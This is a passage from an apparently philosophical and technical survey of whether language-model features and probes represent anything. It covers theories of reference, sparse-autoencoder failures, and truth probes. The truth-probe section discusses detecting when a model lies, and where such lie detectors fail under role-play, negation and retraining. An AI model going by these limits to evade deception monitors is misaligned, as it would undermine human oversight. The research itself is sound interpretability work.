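*Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) sorts the debate into five positions and adds a sixth. The positions differ on whether models grasp how words relate to one another, for instance that buying a car implies buying a vehicle, and on whether anything connects the words to the world.

| Position | Relations between words | Reference to things in the world |
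|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes, because a model's internal structure matches the world's |
| 4 | Yes | Yes, because a model belongs to a chain of speakers |
| 5 | Yes | Only in chatbots, through training on human feedback |
| 6 (Søgaard's own) | Yes | Yes, through both internal structure and chains of speakers |

Søgaard doubts that anyone holds the first position. Models are too small to memorise all of their training text, and they draw correct inferences about sentences that were not in it. They must therefore have learned something about how words relate, and the remaining disagreement is about reference.

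The fourth position comes from Saul Kripke's work on names. People call a man James because his parents named him James and others picked up the name from them, not because he fits a description. Each speaker refers to James by belonging to a chain of speakers that leads back to him. As Rhee reports, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that the words a language model receives have a history of being used to refer to things, so its inputs are more than strings of letters. Steffen Koch developed the idea for names in 2025. If a schoolchild can refer to Napoleon after hearing his name in class, a model trained on thousands of books about him might be able to as well.

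This is also a causal theory, but unlike the ones considered so far, it does not require anyone's use of "Napoleon" to vary with whether Napoleon is present. It requires only that the use descend in the right way from earlier uses of the word, and text-trained models have many connections of this kind. The theory therefore explains well why "Napoleon" refers to Napoleon when a model prints it.

It is less clear that a theory about names explains what an internal feature stands for. A direction in activation space isn't a word, and no community of speakers has used it. Something has to connect the feature with the word, and the theory doesn't explain that connection. Rhee raises the related objection that a chain of use doesn't explain how a model selects what is relevant about a name in context, such as whether "Paris" is the city in France or the one in Texas.

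Søgaard thinks the fourth position is also too generous on its own. Suppose two models train on the sentence "Benny slams the door". One learns to connect "slams" with "door", and the other connects "Benny" with "door". Both have the same causal history with the text, so we can't use the chain to argue that the first understands the sentence better. Even a model that learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would belong to the chain.

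Søgaard argues against the fifth position by imagining a language model already so good at conversation that training on human feedback leaves its weights unchanged. The model before this training and the chatbot after it are identical, but according to that position only the chatbot would refer to anything. If people then copied both, whether a copy referred would depend on which one it came from, which Søgaard finds absurd.

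It is odd that what a model's weights represent could depend on their history, but causal theories often have this consequence. Stampe's photograph is of Judy and not her identical twin only because Judy was the one in front of the camera. Someone who accepts that history determines what a photograph is of can accept that it matters for weights too. Søgaard puts Coelho Mollo and Millière in the fifth group, although they also argue, more tentatively, that learning to predict text might be enough in some limited domains.

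In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein try to avoid choosing between theories of representation by arguing that language models satisfy the main conditions of all of them. They list five conditions: internal states must carry information about the world, cause the system's behaviour, support ordinary patterns of reasoning, match the structure of what they represent, and arise from a process of selection.

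Their causal condition concerns only a state's effects. Researchers can test it by changing the state and observing whether the output changes. A model could pass this test even if no dog had ever affected it, so passing doesn't meet the requirement set by causal theories of representation.

Their condition about information is more relevant. They conclude that if representing something means carrying information about it, there is "no special barrier" for language models. Whether this is right depends on how much information a theory requires. The invented feature that responds to "dog" shares 0.02 bits with the presence of a dog, which is enough if any amount will do, but far too little for Dretske, who required the probability of a dog, given the feature, to be 1. Their main example is a model trained on the moves of a board game, where the text determines the position of every piece,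 whereas ordinary writing determines much less about the world it describes.

### Images, tools and robots

Many current models also process pictures, look things up or control machines. If a user uploads a photograph of the kitchen, the model's activations depend on whether a dog was there when the photograph was taken. A picture can be faked, but it still connects the activations to the scene far more closely than a written description does, because a description depends on what a person decides to mention.

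Tools can have a similar effect. Suppose software lets a model request a thermometer reading and inserts it into the prompt. The activations differ when the room is at 21 degrees rather than 15, so the tool has in effect reconnected the sensor. But the same activations would occur if a user typed "21". Whether they depend on the temperature is therefore a fact about the whole arrangement, not the model alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what bears content in such systems, and suggest that it might be the underlying model or a temporary state of all the components working together.

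They consider neither multimodality (handling images or sound as well as text) nor embodiment (having a body, such as a robot's) necessary or sufficient for reference. In their view, neither is necessary because text can supply the indirect causal connection, and training that rewards accurate answers can supply the selection.

They argue that neither training on images nor having a robot body is sufficient, and give examples of systems that have one of these but lack the right training. CLIP was trained on images as well as text, but its states may represent only patterns in the pixels. SayCan is a robot that uses a language model to break a request into steps. Asked to help with a spilled drink, it can find a sponge and wipe up the spill. But the developers didn't use the robot's successes and failures to train the language model further, so the robot's body made no difference to what the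 language model's states were about.

Coelho Mollo and Millière take a different view of RT-2, which started from models trained on text and images and then learned to turn pictures and instructions into a robot's movements. That training can favour states that carry information about objects because the information helps the robot handle them. In their blog post, they say the same of newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics.

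Their reasons for "not sufficient" come from the selection half of their account. Someone who cares only about the causal requirement could accept all their examples and still think a camera changes a great deal, because it gives a model states that depend on the present scene. CLIP would satisfy the causal requirement for dogs much more easily than a text-only model.

An early version of their paper contains a thought experiment in which millions of people receive an implant at birth that records everything they sense and every movement they make. Developers then train a model to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The model would learn how words go with sights, sounds and movements, but, like a language model, it would have only second-hand contact with the world.

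Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the two models differ only in how much information about the world their data contain. That seems right about training, since both models learn from other people's encounters with the world. But it understates one difference: the implant records only what reaches someone's senses, while a writer can describe a dog that never existed. Recordings of a lifetime would include plenty of novels and lies, but also encounters with real dogs.

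### Matching the structure of the world

The third of Søgaard's positions offers a way around all this. On a structural theory, internal states represent things because the relations among the states match the relations among the things, as distances on a map match distances on the ground. Suppose $m$ assigns a thing in the world to each internal state. There is a structural correspondence if, for some relation $R$ among the states and some relation $S$ among the things,

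$$R(v_1, v_2) \quad \text{if and only if} \quad S(m(v_1), m(v_2))$$

for every pair of states. $R$ might be "lies close to" in activation space, and $S$ might be "looks similar to". Nothing in the formula says that the things caused the states.

Researchers have found such correspondences in models that learned only from text. As Williams describes, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) gave three language models prompts containing colour words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive". They compared the models' activations with CIELAB, a standard system that places each colour at a point in three dimensions. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. The match was modest but too good to be due to chance.

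Goldstein and Levinstein describe a related experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 examples of how some colour words correspond to mixtures of red, green and blue light. Even when all the examples were reds, GPT-3 could predict the mixtures for blues. This suggests that it had already learned how the colours relate to one another and needed only a few examples to match them to mixtures.

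But structural correspondences are easy to find. Three states that lie in a row in activation space match three towns along a road, three dates or three prices. Williams gives the example of a frog whose brain states happen to match the distances among asteroids in a far galaxy. The brain states don't represent the asteroids, because the match has nothing to do with how the frog survives. Most structural theories therefore require a system to exploit the correspondence, meaning that the match must help explain why the system succeeds at something.

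Williams divides this into two tests. The first is whether the rest of the system responds to the relation among the states. Neurons differ slightly in colour, and somebody could map their colours to things in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to the colours. Language models do seem to use some relations among their states. Jack Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that models answer questions about capitals partly by adding a certain vector to the activations. The vector that takes "Poland" to "Warsaw" also tends to take "China" to "Beijing", though adding the vector had no effect in 37% of cases.

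The second test is whether the model's success depends on its activations matching the world. This is harder for a text-trained model to pass, because people's use of colour words also has a structure. If "red" shares more contexts with "orange" than "green" does, activations that match the statistics of the words will also match the colours. The match with the colours could then be a side effect of matching the text. The distality problem therefore returns, because the structure of the text is a nearer candidate for what the activations represent.

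Søgaard is more optimistic. Studies have found that models perform better when their structure is closer to that of other languages or of databases of facts, which suggests that the match contributes to their success. This is the right sort of evidence, but it can't easily show whether a model's states depend on the world or only on text, because a model that captured word statistics more accurately would presumably also do better on the tests and match the database more closely.

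Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that hardly anyone hears about it for a while. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but has succeeded if its task is to predict what people are likely to write next, because most people still write "Warsaw". We need to know which task the model is performing before we can say whether its success depends on Poland or on sentences about Poland.

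Williams looks for the answer in how the model was trained. Training to predict text rewards the model for choosing probable words, which favours the view that its states represent sentences about Poland rather than Poland itself. Later training on people's ratings may support a different description of the task. Williams concludes that text-trained models could represent the world through structure, but that more experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

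The structural theory thus depends partly on history. The pattern among a model's states may determine which structure they represent, but not whether that structure belongs to colours or to colour words. On Williams's approach, the model's training determines that, so a defender who adopted the theory to avoid the problem of the long causal chain still has to examine the training.

### Whether models converge on one picture of reality

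In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as models improve, their internal representations become more alike because all of them approximate the same underlying reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's theory that the things we perceive are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

As Landau and Keren explain, the evidence comes from a measure called kernel alignment. It takes a set of inputs and records how similar a model's activations are for each pair. One simple choice is the dot product:

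$$K_f(x_i, x_j) = f(x_i) \cdot f(x_j)$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's activation vector for input $x$. The researchers then compare these similarities across two models. Suppose an image model produces similar activations for pictures of a dog and a wolf but not for a picture of a teapot, and a language model does the same for captions of those pictures. The two models will have high alignment, even if the vectors themselves have different lengths and no numbers in common. Huh and colleagues found that alignment increased as models became larger and did better on standard tests. This held for models with different designs, and even between image models and language models.

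Landau and Keren think the measure can't support the conclusion about reality, though they don't object to the measure itself. Two maps of an imaginary island can match perfectly because both mapmakers relied on the same novel. Likewise, agreement between models shows that they organise their inputs in similar ways, but not what their states stand for or when those states would be wrong. Landau and Keren accept a weaker reading of the hypothesis, on which models converge on a shared statistical description of whatever produces their data.

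Another problem with the evidence is that larger models could appear to converge even if they had nothing in common. Fabian Gröger and colleagues (2026), whose work Landau and Keren summarise, proved that the number of possible accidental correlations grows as models become larger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that any one pair of layers from two models has a 0.1% chance of reaching a high similarity score by accident, and that researchers report the best pair. Two models with 10 layers each have 100 pairs, so if the pairs are independent, there is about a 10% chance that at least one will reach that score. With 40 layers each, there are 1,600 pairs and the chance is about 80%.

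When Gröger and colleagues controlled for the growth in accidental matches, many of the alignment effects disappeared, but some agreement on local structure remained. For example, two models might both place dogs near wolves but differ in where they place animals as a group relative to kitchenware. Gröger and colleagues call this an "Aristotelian" view, in contrast to the Platonic one. Landau and Keren take the result as a practical example of the trouble with inferring content from correlation.

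If some agreement between image models and language models survives such controls, it is still evidence about the causal chain. An image model that has never processed a word must have learned from pictures that dogs resemble wolves. If a language model has learned the same thing from text, then some of the structure of the visible world has probably passed through people's writing into the model's weights. This supports Coelho Mollo and Millière's claim about the imprint of the world on language. The agreement doesn't show whether the language model's states stand for the animals or for the way people write about them, because the writing has that structure too.

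## Evidence from correlation: probes and feature activations

Most claims about what a feature represents begin with a correlation. But a direction that correlates with one property usually correlates with several others, and part of the correlation may come from the probe or the dictionary rather than the network.

### What a probe's score is worth

Researchers often evaluate a probe by its AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A probe that guesses at random scores about 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.0. Researchers need to compare even a high score with a baseline.

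A probe may score well because it learned the task itself, since a probe with enough weights can fit almost any set of labels. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control in which each word gets a random label and a second probe is trained to predict those labels. If the second probe does nearly as well as the original, the original probe's score is weak evidence about the network.

Another control repeats the measurement on a network with random weights. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how Adam Karvonen and colleagues used this control in 2024 when studying models trained on chess transcripts. Probes on an untrained model scored 0.89 for whether a player still had the right to castle. The model had not been trained on chess, but castling rights correlate with the move number and the form of the transcript, and a network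 with random weights preserves information about both.

A low score can also mislead, because a linear probe can fail even when the network has the information. Suppose a network stores two rare features, each either 0 or 1, in the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. When $h$ is 1, the first feature is present; when it is −1, the second is; and when it is 0, usually neither is. A decoder that can set negative numbers to zero can recover both features almost perfectly, as long as they rarely occur together, but a linear probe can never explain more than half of the variation in either one.

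### Information that the network doesn't use

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, built a tiny network to show what a perfect probe can miss. It takes three whole numbers, $i$, $j$ and $k$, and has three hidden units:

$$h_1 = i + j, \qquad h_2 = i + j + k, \qquad h_3 = k$$

$$\text{output} = 0 \cdot h_1 + 1 \cdot h_2 + 0 \cdot h_3$$

For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the units have the values 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe reads $i + j$ from the first unit without error on every possible input. But deleting that unit leaves the output at 9, because the unit's weight on the output is zero.

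A probe on the whole layer would be even less informative. With the first unit removed, it could still recover $i + j$ by subtracting the third unit from the second, since 9 − 4 = 5. The network never performs this subtraction, so the information is present only in the sense that someone could work it out.

Whether the first unit stands for $i + j$ depends on whether content requires use, and the probe's perfect score fits either answer.

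This also happens outside toy networks. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare it with human vision. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Hu, Jiang and colleagues recommend linking whatever a probe finds to later states or to behaviour before saying that the system uses it.

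### Specificity and sensitivity

For a single feature, two rates matter most. Its specificity for a property is the share of its firings on which the property is present. Its sensitivity is the share of cases with the property on which it fires. The invented dog feature had a specificity of 0.79 for dogs and a sensitivity of 0.90. (Statisticians call the first figure precision and use "specificity" for something else.)

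Early work on SAEs focused more on specificity. For example, a 2023 dictionary for a one-layer language model contained a feature for Arabic script. Arabic text made up only 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Features are usually named by reading the passages that activate them most. This method has the same bias, because it shows when a feature fires but not when it should have fired and didn't.

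*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measured sensitivity by giving a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, asking it to write ten more like them, and counting how many of the new passages activated the feature. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for dictionaries of about 65,000 entries on Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for dictionaries of a million entries.

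Some features did much worse than average. Of 1,347 features with very good interpretability scores in one of the largest dictionaries, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The new passages don't seem to be the cause. When people compared passages that had failed to activate a feature with passages that did activate it, they rated 79% of the failures "indistinguishable", against 83% for a sample of activating passages. Tian and colleagues also left out rare features and features that stopped firing on shortened versions of their own examples. That removed 79% of the features in the million-entry dictionaries, so the published averages for those dictionaries cover only the remaining 21%.

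These figures all depend on someone's judgment of which passages are similar. Chess avoids this problem because the position of every piece is a matter of fact. In the study by Karvonen and colleagues, the best dictionaries scored 0.48 for how well single features picked out properties of the board, while linear probes on the same activations scored 0.98. The activations contained the information, but the dictionaries hadn't captured each property in a single feature.

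Artificial data provide even stronger evidence because the true features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) builds activations from 16,384 features that the researchers chose in advance, and scores each dictionary entry on how precisely and how completely it matches its nearest true feature. According to Shi and colleagues, the two scores trade off as the number of active entries changes, so setting that number also determines which kind of mistake the dictionary will make.

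### The coffee feature that fires on coffins

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined SAE features from Llama 3.1, an open-weight language model, using labels written by another model. One feature's activations matched its label, "mentions of coffee and related terms". It was active on words such as "coffee" and "espresso" in an English passage, and on the corresponding words in German and Japanese versions of the passage.

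A feature eleven layers later was labelled "references to coffee". It fired on the token "coff", so it also fired on "coffin", not just "coffee shop". A feature labelled "Morocco" fired on "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals".

If the second feature means coffee, its firing on "coffin" is not a mistake by Fodor's test. The test counts a firing as a mistake only if the wrong cause's ability to trigger the feature depends on the right cause's ability to do so. If everybody began to spell coffee "kawa", the feature would presumably stop firing on passages about coffee but keep firing on "coffin", which would still be spelled the same way. Its response to "coffin" therefore doesn't depend on its response to coffee.

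Ronge and colleagues conclude that the feature refers to the token and not to the drink, and this seems right. "Coff" would be an odd concept for a person to have, but it is reasonable for a language model to represent it, especially in layer 29 of 32, where the model is close to producing a token. The label is wrong because coffee is a much more common subject than coffins, so a labeller who reads a sample of activating passages will mostly read about coffee.

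Apparent errors in other features are harder to explain by changing the label. One feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" did not fire on the word "coffee" alone but fired after "cup of" and "drank", even in "cup of poison". Perhaps the feature represents something that somebody drinks, in which case firing in "cup of poison" is not an error either.

A feature labelled "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" was active on 96.67% of all tokens. If 1% of tokens came from discussions of climate change, learning that the feature was active on a token would raise the probability that the token came from such a discussion to at most 1.03%. If the feature meant climate change, nearly all of its firings would be errors, which is a good reason to doubt that it does. How strongly it fires might still carry information, but we can't learn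 from the label what that information is.

### Features that fall silent

A feature may also miss cases because another feature activates on them instead, which David Chanin and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues summarise, called absorption. They found a feature in a Gemma dictionary that was active on words beginning with S and agreed well with a probe for the first letter. It did not activate on "short", but a feature for that particular word did.

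The cause is the penalty that SAE training puts on active entries. Suppose the network marks "begins with S" with a direction $w_1$ and the word "short" with a direction $w_2$ at right angles to it, each of length 1. On "short", the activation vector is $w_1 + w_2$. A dictionary can rebuild it in two ways:

| Dictionary entries | Active on "short" | Result | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ and $w_2$ | Both | $w_1 + w_2$ | 2 |
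| $w_1$ and $(w_1 + w_2)$ | Only the second | $w_1 + w_2$ | 1 |

Both dictionaries rebuild the activation perfectly, and both use $w_1$ alone for other words beginning with S. The penalty is smaller for the second, so training favours it, even though its S feature has an exception for "short". Chanin and colleagues found average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in larger dictionaries. However, they tested only spelling, and the rates depend on thresholds they set by hand.

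Probability-based measures of content would probably assign this feature the content "begins with S and isn't 'short'", since that best matches when it fires. But in the example above, the network marks "short" as beginning with S just as clearly as it marks any other word, so the exception exists only in the dictionary of features. It would be a mistake to conclude that the network has an odd concept or that it fails to represent how "short" is spelled.

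### Features of networks that have learned nothing

SAEs also find features in networks with random weights. For chess, though, using such a network as a control shows a clear effect of training. When Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained network, the score for identifying properties of the board fell from 0.48 to 0.11, and the score for reconstructing the whole board fell from 0.85 to 0.01.

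Tests on ordinary language are worse at telling good SAEs from bad ones. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but fixed parts of the SAE at their random starting values, or let its directions move only a little. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for how well a language model could describe their features, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. When a single feature had to detect a named concept, they scored 0.69 against 0.72. Shi and colleagues point out that the rest of each SAE was still trained, so the result doesn't make SAEs worthless. But a good description score is little evidence that training found the right directions.

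An older experiment supports the same point without an SAE. In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues showed people the sentences that most strongly activated various directions in BERT, an early language model. People found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. The patterns arose because similar sentences lie near one another in activation space, so almost any direction will be strongly activated by a group of similar sentences.

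These cases involve no error, and their content, if they have any, needn't be odd. Even a random direction depends lawfully on the input, so if lawful dependence were enough for content, untrained networks would be full of representations.

### Dictionaries that change with size, seed and design

When researchers train a larger dictionary, several features often replace one. Ronge and colleagues cite an SAE for one of Anthropic's models in which a San Francisco feature became two features in a larger dictionary and eleven in one larger still. A dictionary can split a feature even when the data has no finer structure, so a split alone doesn't show that the larger dictionary has found more detail. Makelov and colleagues (2025) generated data from two clusters and showed that a dictionary with 1,000 random entries could get a lower training loss than the best possible dictionary with two.

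Changing the random seed has a milder effect. Patrick Leask and colleagues trained two small dictionaries from different starting points, and 94% of the entries in the first had a close match in the second. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the features that recurred across runs carried most of the information that mattered for reconstructing activations and predicting text. The unstable features responded mainly to rare surface forms. Their individual directions changed from run to run but stayed within the same low-dimensional subspace.

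Unstable features may be different ways of dividing up the same group of dimensions, much as two surveyors can lay different grids over the same field. If so, the whole group is a better candidate for a vehicle than any one direction, and a single direction may not stand for anything in particular.

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) also show, in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, that each SAE design can find only concepts with a certain shape. In a standard SAE, a feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can't isolate a concept whose examples lie in the middle of examples of other concepts. A design that allows the same number of active features on every input does badly when some concepts need more dimensions than that number.

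In one test by Korznikov and colleagues with 3,200 known directions, two popular dictionary designs explained about two thirds of the variation in the data but recovered only three of the directions, while a third design recovered nearly all of them. If a dictionary for a language model has no feature for deception, the dictionary's design may be the reason.

### What truth probes detect

Probes for truth bring these problems together, and a good deal depends on them, because a working one might show when a model is lying. The usual recipe comes from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark. They collected simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false, and recorded the activation vector at the end of each. One version of their probe is just the difference between two averages:

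$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{true}} - \bar{a}_{\text{false}}$$

A direction fitted to separate true from false statements about cities often works on other subjects, which suggests that it isn't specific to cities. But true statements about cities are also statements that people commonly make and that a language model assigns high probability, so the direction could track either of those properties instead of truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found good transfer to logical combinations and to question answering, but warns that its probes probably capture the overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs. Training on human text favors tracking what people say more directly than it favors tracking what is true.

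#### Negated statements

The first thing to separate from truth is the form of the sentence. Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed a model in which the activation for a statement is

$$a = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the average for statements of that kind, $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. $t_G$ is a general truth direction, and $t_P$ is a truth direction that reverses when the statement is negated.

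A probe fitted only on affirmative statements learns the sum $t_G + t_P$. If we apply it to a true negated statement, such as "Paris is not in Japan", the score, relative to the average, is

$$(t_G + t_P) \cdot (t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2$$

If $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, this quantity is negative, and the probe ranks true negated statements below false ones, even though it would score very well on every test of affirmative statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that factual truth is separate from this kind of confounding feature only in a model's middle layers, so the choice of layer can determine what a probe measures.

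#### What the model finds likely

A direct way to test for likelihood is to train a probe on it. Marks and Tegmark made a dataset of non-factual text that continues with either a likely or an unlikely token. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on this dataset and tested them on true and false statements. Probes that used a description of what a layer does to its input transferred better than the usual probes, which use the activation itself. The paper takes this as evidence that the better probes had captured the act of producing a truthful statement. A less favorable interpretation is that a probe for likelihood can be mistaken for a probe for truth.

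There is also some contrary evidence. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), a direction fitted on only fifty questions and answers separated correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.693, well above the score from using the probability of the answer's tokens, so the direction isn't simply a copy of that probability. But 0.693 is far from perfect, and the probability of an exact string depends on its length and wording. The direction might be a better internal measure of how plausible a claim is.

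#### What people commonly assert

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared false statements that many people of a past era believed and asserted with false statements that they would also have considered false. A probe trained to separate the two was nearly orthogonal to the truth probe. The model therefore has a direction for whether people of that era would have accepted a statement, and this direction is distinct from whatever the truth probe detects.

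This is evidence against the idea that the truth probe responds to every kind of endorsement. The probe could still be tracking present-day consensus, since almost everything in the usual datasets is both true and generally accepted. The paper says that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood.

#### What the model has come to accept

*Social Priors* (2026) has perhaps the most revealing design. It fitted a general truth direction on one model, Qwen3-32B, using statements about cities and Spanish–English translations, and then froze it. Next it applied the direction to copies of the model that had been trained further on texts describing rival "worlds", which contradict one another. On ordinary statements the direction still worked, with a median AUROC of 0.96 across 15 models. (Even so, at a threshold that let through 1% of false statements, the median model's probe caught only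 half of the true ones.)

The reading fell when the researchers negated the claims of a model's own world and rose when they negated the claims of the worlds it rejected, in all 12 cases that they could test. Familiar words can't explain this, because a claim and its negation share nearly all their words. Truth can't explain it either, since the rival worlds can't all be true. The reading along this direction changed with what each model had learned to accept, or to expect.

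Acceptance can also change during a conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe on a model's first answer, froze it, and applied it to the same questions after the user's next message. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading moved with the answer the model kept, even though the facts hadn't changed between the two turns.

#### The answer that the instructions call for

When a model follows its instructions, the true answer and the prescribed answer may match perfectly. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a probe fitted only in such contexts can't distinguish the two, and that testing it on more examples of the same kind will never reveal the problem. The probe fails in other contexts even though the activations still contain the truth. Adding labelled cases where the two answers differed raised the AUROC for truth to 1.000 in the final layer of the main test model.

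*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) sets up a similar conflict with role-play. The model first answers each question five times in its normal role as an assistant, and an answer counts as its "default belief" only if it is consistent. The model then plays a character who says the opposite, and the researchers test whether a probe still recovers the default belief. This separates the model's usual answer from the character's, but not from the truth, because the researchers drop every question the assistant gets wrong.

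#### Statements that are neither true nor false

A truth probe with two labels has to classify every statement as true or false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a third label, "neither", for statements that the model's knowledge doesn't settle, and finds that common linear classifiers don't give reliable directions for truth. Under its definition, a statement counts as true for a model if the model's knowledge makes it probable enough, even if the statement is in fact false.

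*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and treats the output of such a three-way probe as what the model believes, whatever the correct label is. This has the advantage of allowing the model to have false beliefs. But it rules out any error in the probe's measurement of those beliefs, so the probe's output can't also be evidence for what the model believes.

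#### Truth or acceptance

These experiments make it unlikely that truth probes simply detect truth. The best ones seem to track what a model currently accepts as true, though likelihood remains a serious alternative explanation. But in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, a probe's accuracy could drop to chance when judging a statement required counting over a list of more than two items. The direction may not cover such statements, or the model may not have computed the answer by the time of the measurement.

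The results for the rival worlds fit two readings of the direction equally well. It may mean "true", in which case the retrained models are often in error, or it may mean something like "accepted here", in which case it correctly represents what they accept. Both readings predict a closer correlation with acceptance than with truth, so the correlation doesn't show that the direction stands for acceptance. Similarly, a brain state that occurs whenever a person accepts a statement would correlate better with acceptance than with truth, because people accept many false things. It would still be natural to say that the state represents the statement as true, and that the person is wrong if the statement is false.

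### How far correlation reaches

Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels, according to the evidence each needs. A claim can hold at one level without holding at those below, so they don't regard the levels as a strict hierarchy.

| Level | What the claim says |
|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The activations help to predict the property |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated kind of decoder, such as a linear probe, can read the property to a stated accuracy |
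| 3. Identification | The method has recovered the network's own direction |
| 4. Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when rebuilt activations replace the real ones |
| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour by the route that the claim describes |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation correctly predicts what would happen in cases it was not fitted to |

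"Representation" here has the permissive sense in which heart rate represents excitement. A good probe with proper controls establishes the first two levels by correlation alone. Correlation can establish the third only if somebody built the data and knows the true directions, or if there are independent grounds for the method's assumptions. The seed and size experiments are reasons for caution about those assumptions in language models.

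The last three levels require researchers to change something inside the network or predict the result of a change. In the network that Geiger and colleagues built, the first unit reaches the second level for $i + j$ with a perfect score but fails at the fifth.

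## Evidence from changing internal states

We know the first unit of that three-unit network is idle because deleting it leaves the output at 9. In experiments like this, called interventions, a researcher changes an internal state directly, lets the rest of the network run as usual, and compares the output with that of an ordinary run.

### Ablation, swapping and steering

Suppose a layer has two entries and a feature is the direction $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1. On some input the activation vector is $a = (3, 1)$, so the feature's value $v \cdot a$ is 2.6.

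Ablation removes the feature by subtracting the part of the vector that lies along $v$:

$$a' = a - (v \cdot a)\,v = (3, 1) - 2.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, -1.08)$$

The feature's value is now zero, and nothing at right angles to $v$ has changed. If the output changes, something along $v$ affected it on this input.

Swapping, also called activation patching or an interchange intervention, gives the feature the value it has on a different input. If that value is 4.6, the researcher runs the first input again and raises the feature from 2.6 to 4.6, which gives the vector (4.2, 2.6). An advantage over ablation is that the network produces the value 4.6 by itself, whereas it may never produce a zero. We also expect a swap to produce a particular new output, not just some change.

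Steering adds a chosen multiple of the direction. Adding $10v$ gives the vector (9, 9) and raises the feature's value to 12.6. If the feature never exceeds 5 on ordinary text, the later layers now receive a value that never occurred in training.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, combines interventions with probes to test claims about content. The proposal is that a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

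1. It carries information about the property.
2. The system uses that information to perform its task.
3. It can misrepresent the property.

A probe that predicts the property on new inputs is enough for the first criterion.

For the second, the researcher destroys the information and checks whether the output gets worse "in an expected way". For example, a model continuing a sentence that begins "The man with the children" might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If a state carries the information that the subject is singular, destroying that information should move the probabilities towards 50–50. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its output may be worse, but the change has nothing to do with singular and plural.

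Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the information, so removing the direction that one probe uses might leave the same information available in another form. Harding therefore requires the change to reduce the certainty of every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for the later layers. The change must also leave other properties nearly untouched, because the verb could also come out wrong if the change scrambled the model's information about which noun goes with which verb. Researchers can't check every other property, but they can compare the side effects with those of random changes of the same size.

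A researcher can test for misrepresentation by correcting a suspected error. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because one of its states marks "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the state until the probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving other properties unchanged. If BERT now rates the sentence as more grammatical, the state had been misrepresenting the word.

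This is a better test of error than any probe score, but whether our hypothetical dog feature misrepresents a dimly lit fox still depends on the classifier's task. Harding stipulates the task and accepts that representation is then relative to it. This leaves open whether a text-trained model has tasks that involve the world, independently of what people take it to be doing.

### From Texas to California

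In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answered "Austin". It could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, or by having memorised a similar sentence.

The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that replaces the model's neurons with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They used it to graph which features contributed to which others on the prompt, then grouped features with related meanings, such as "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". They settled the labels and groups before measuring the effect of any change.

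The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph against the original model. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting the features to a negative multiple of their usual values. Inhibiting the "Dallas" group lowered activity in the "Texas" and "say Austin" groups but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" group lowered activity in "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged.

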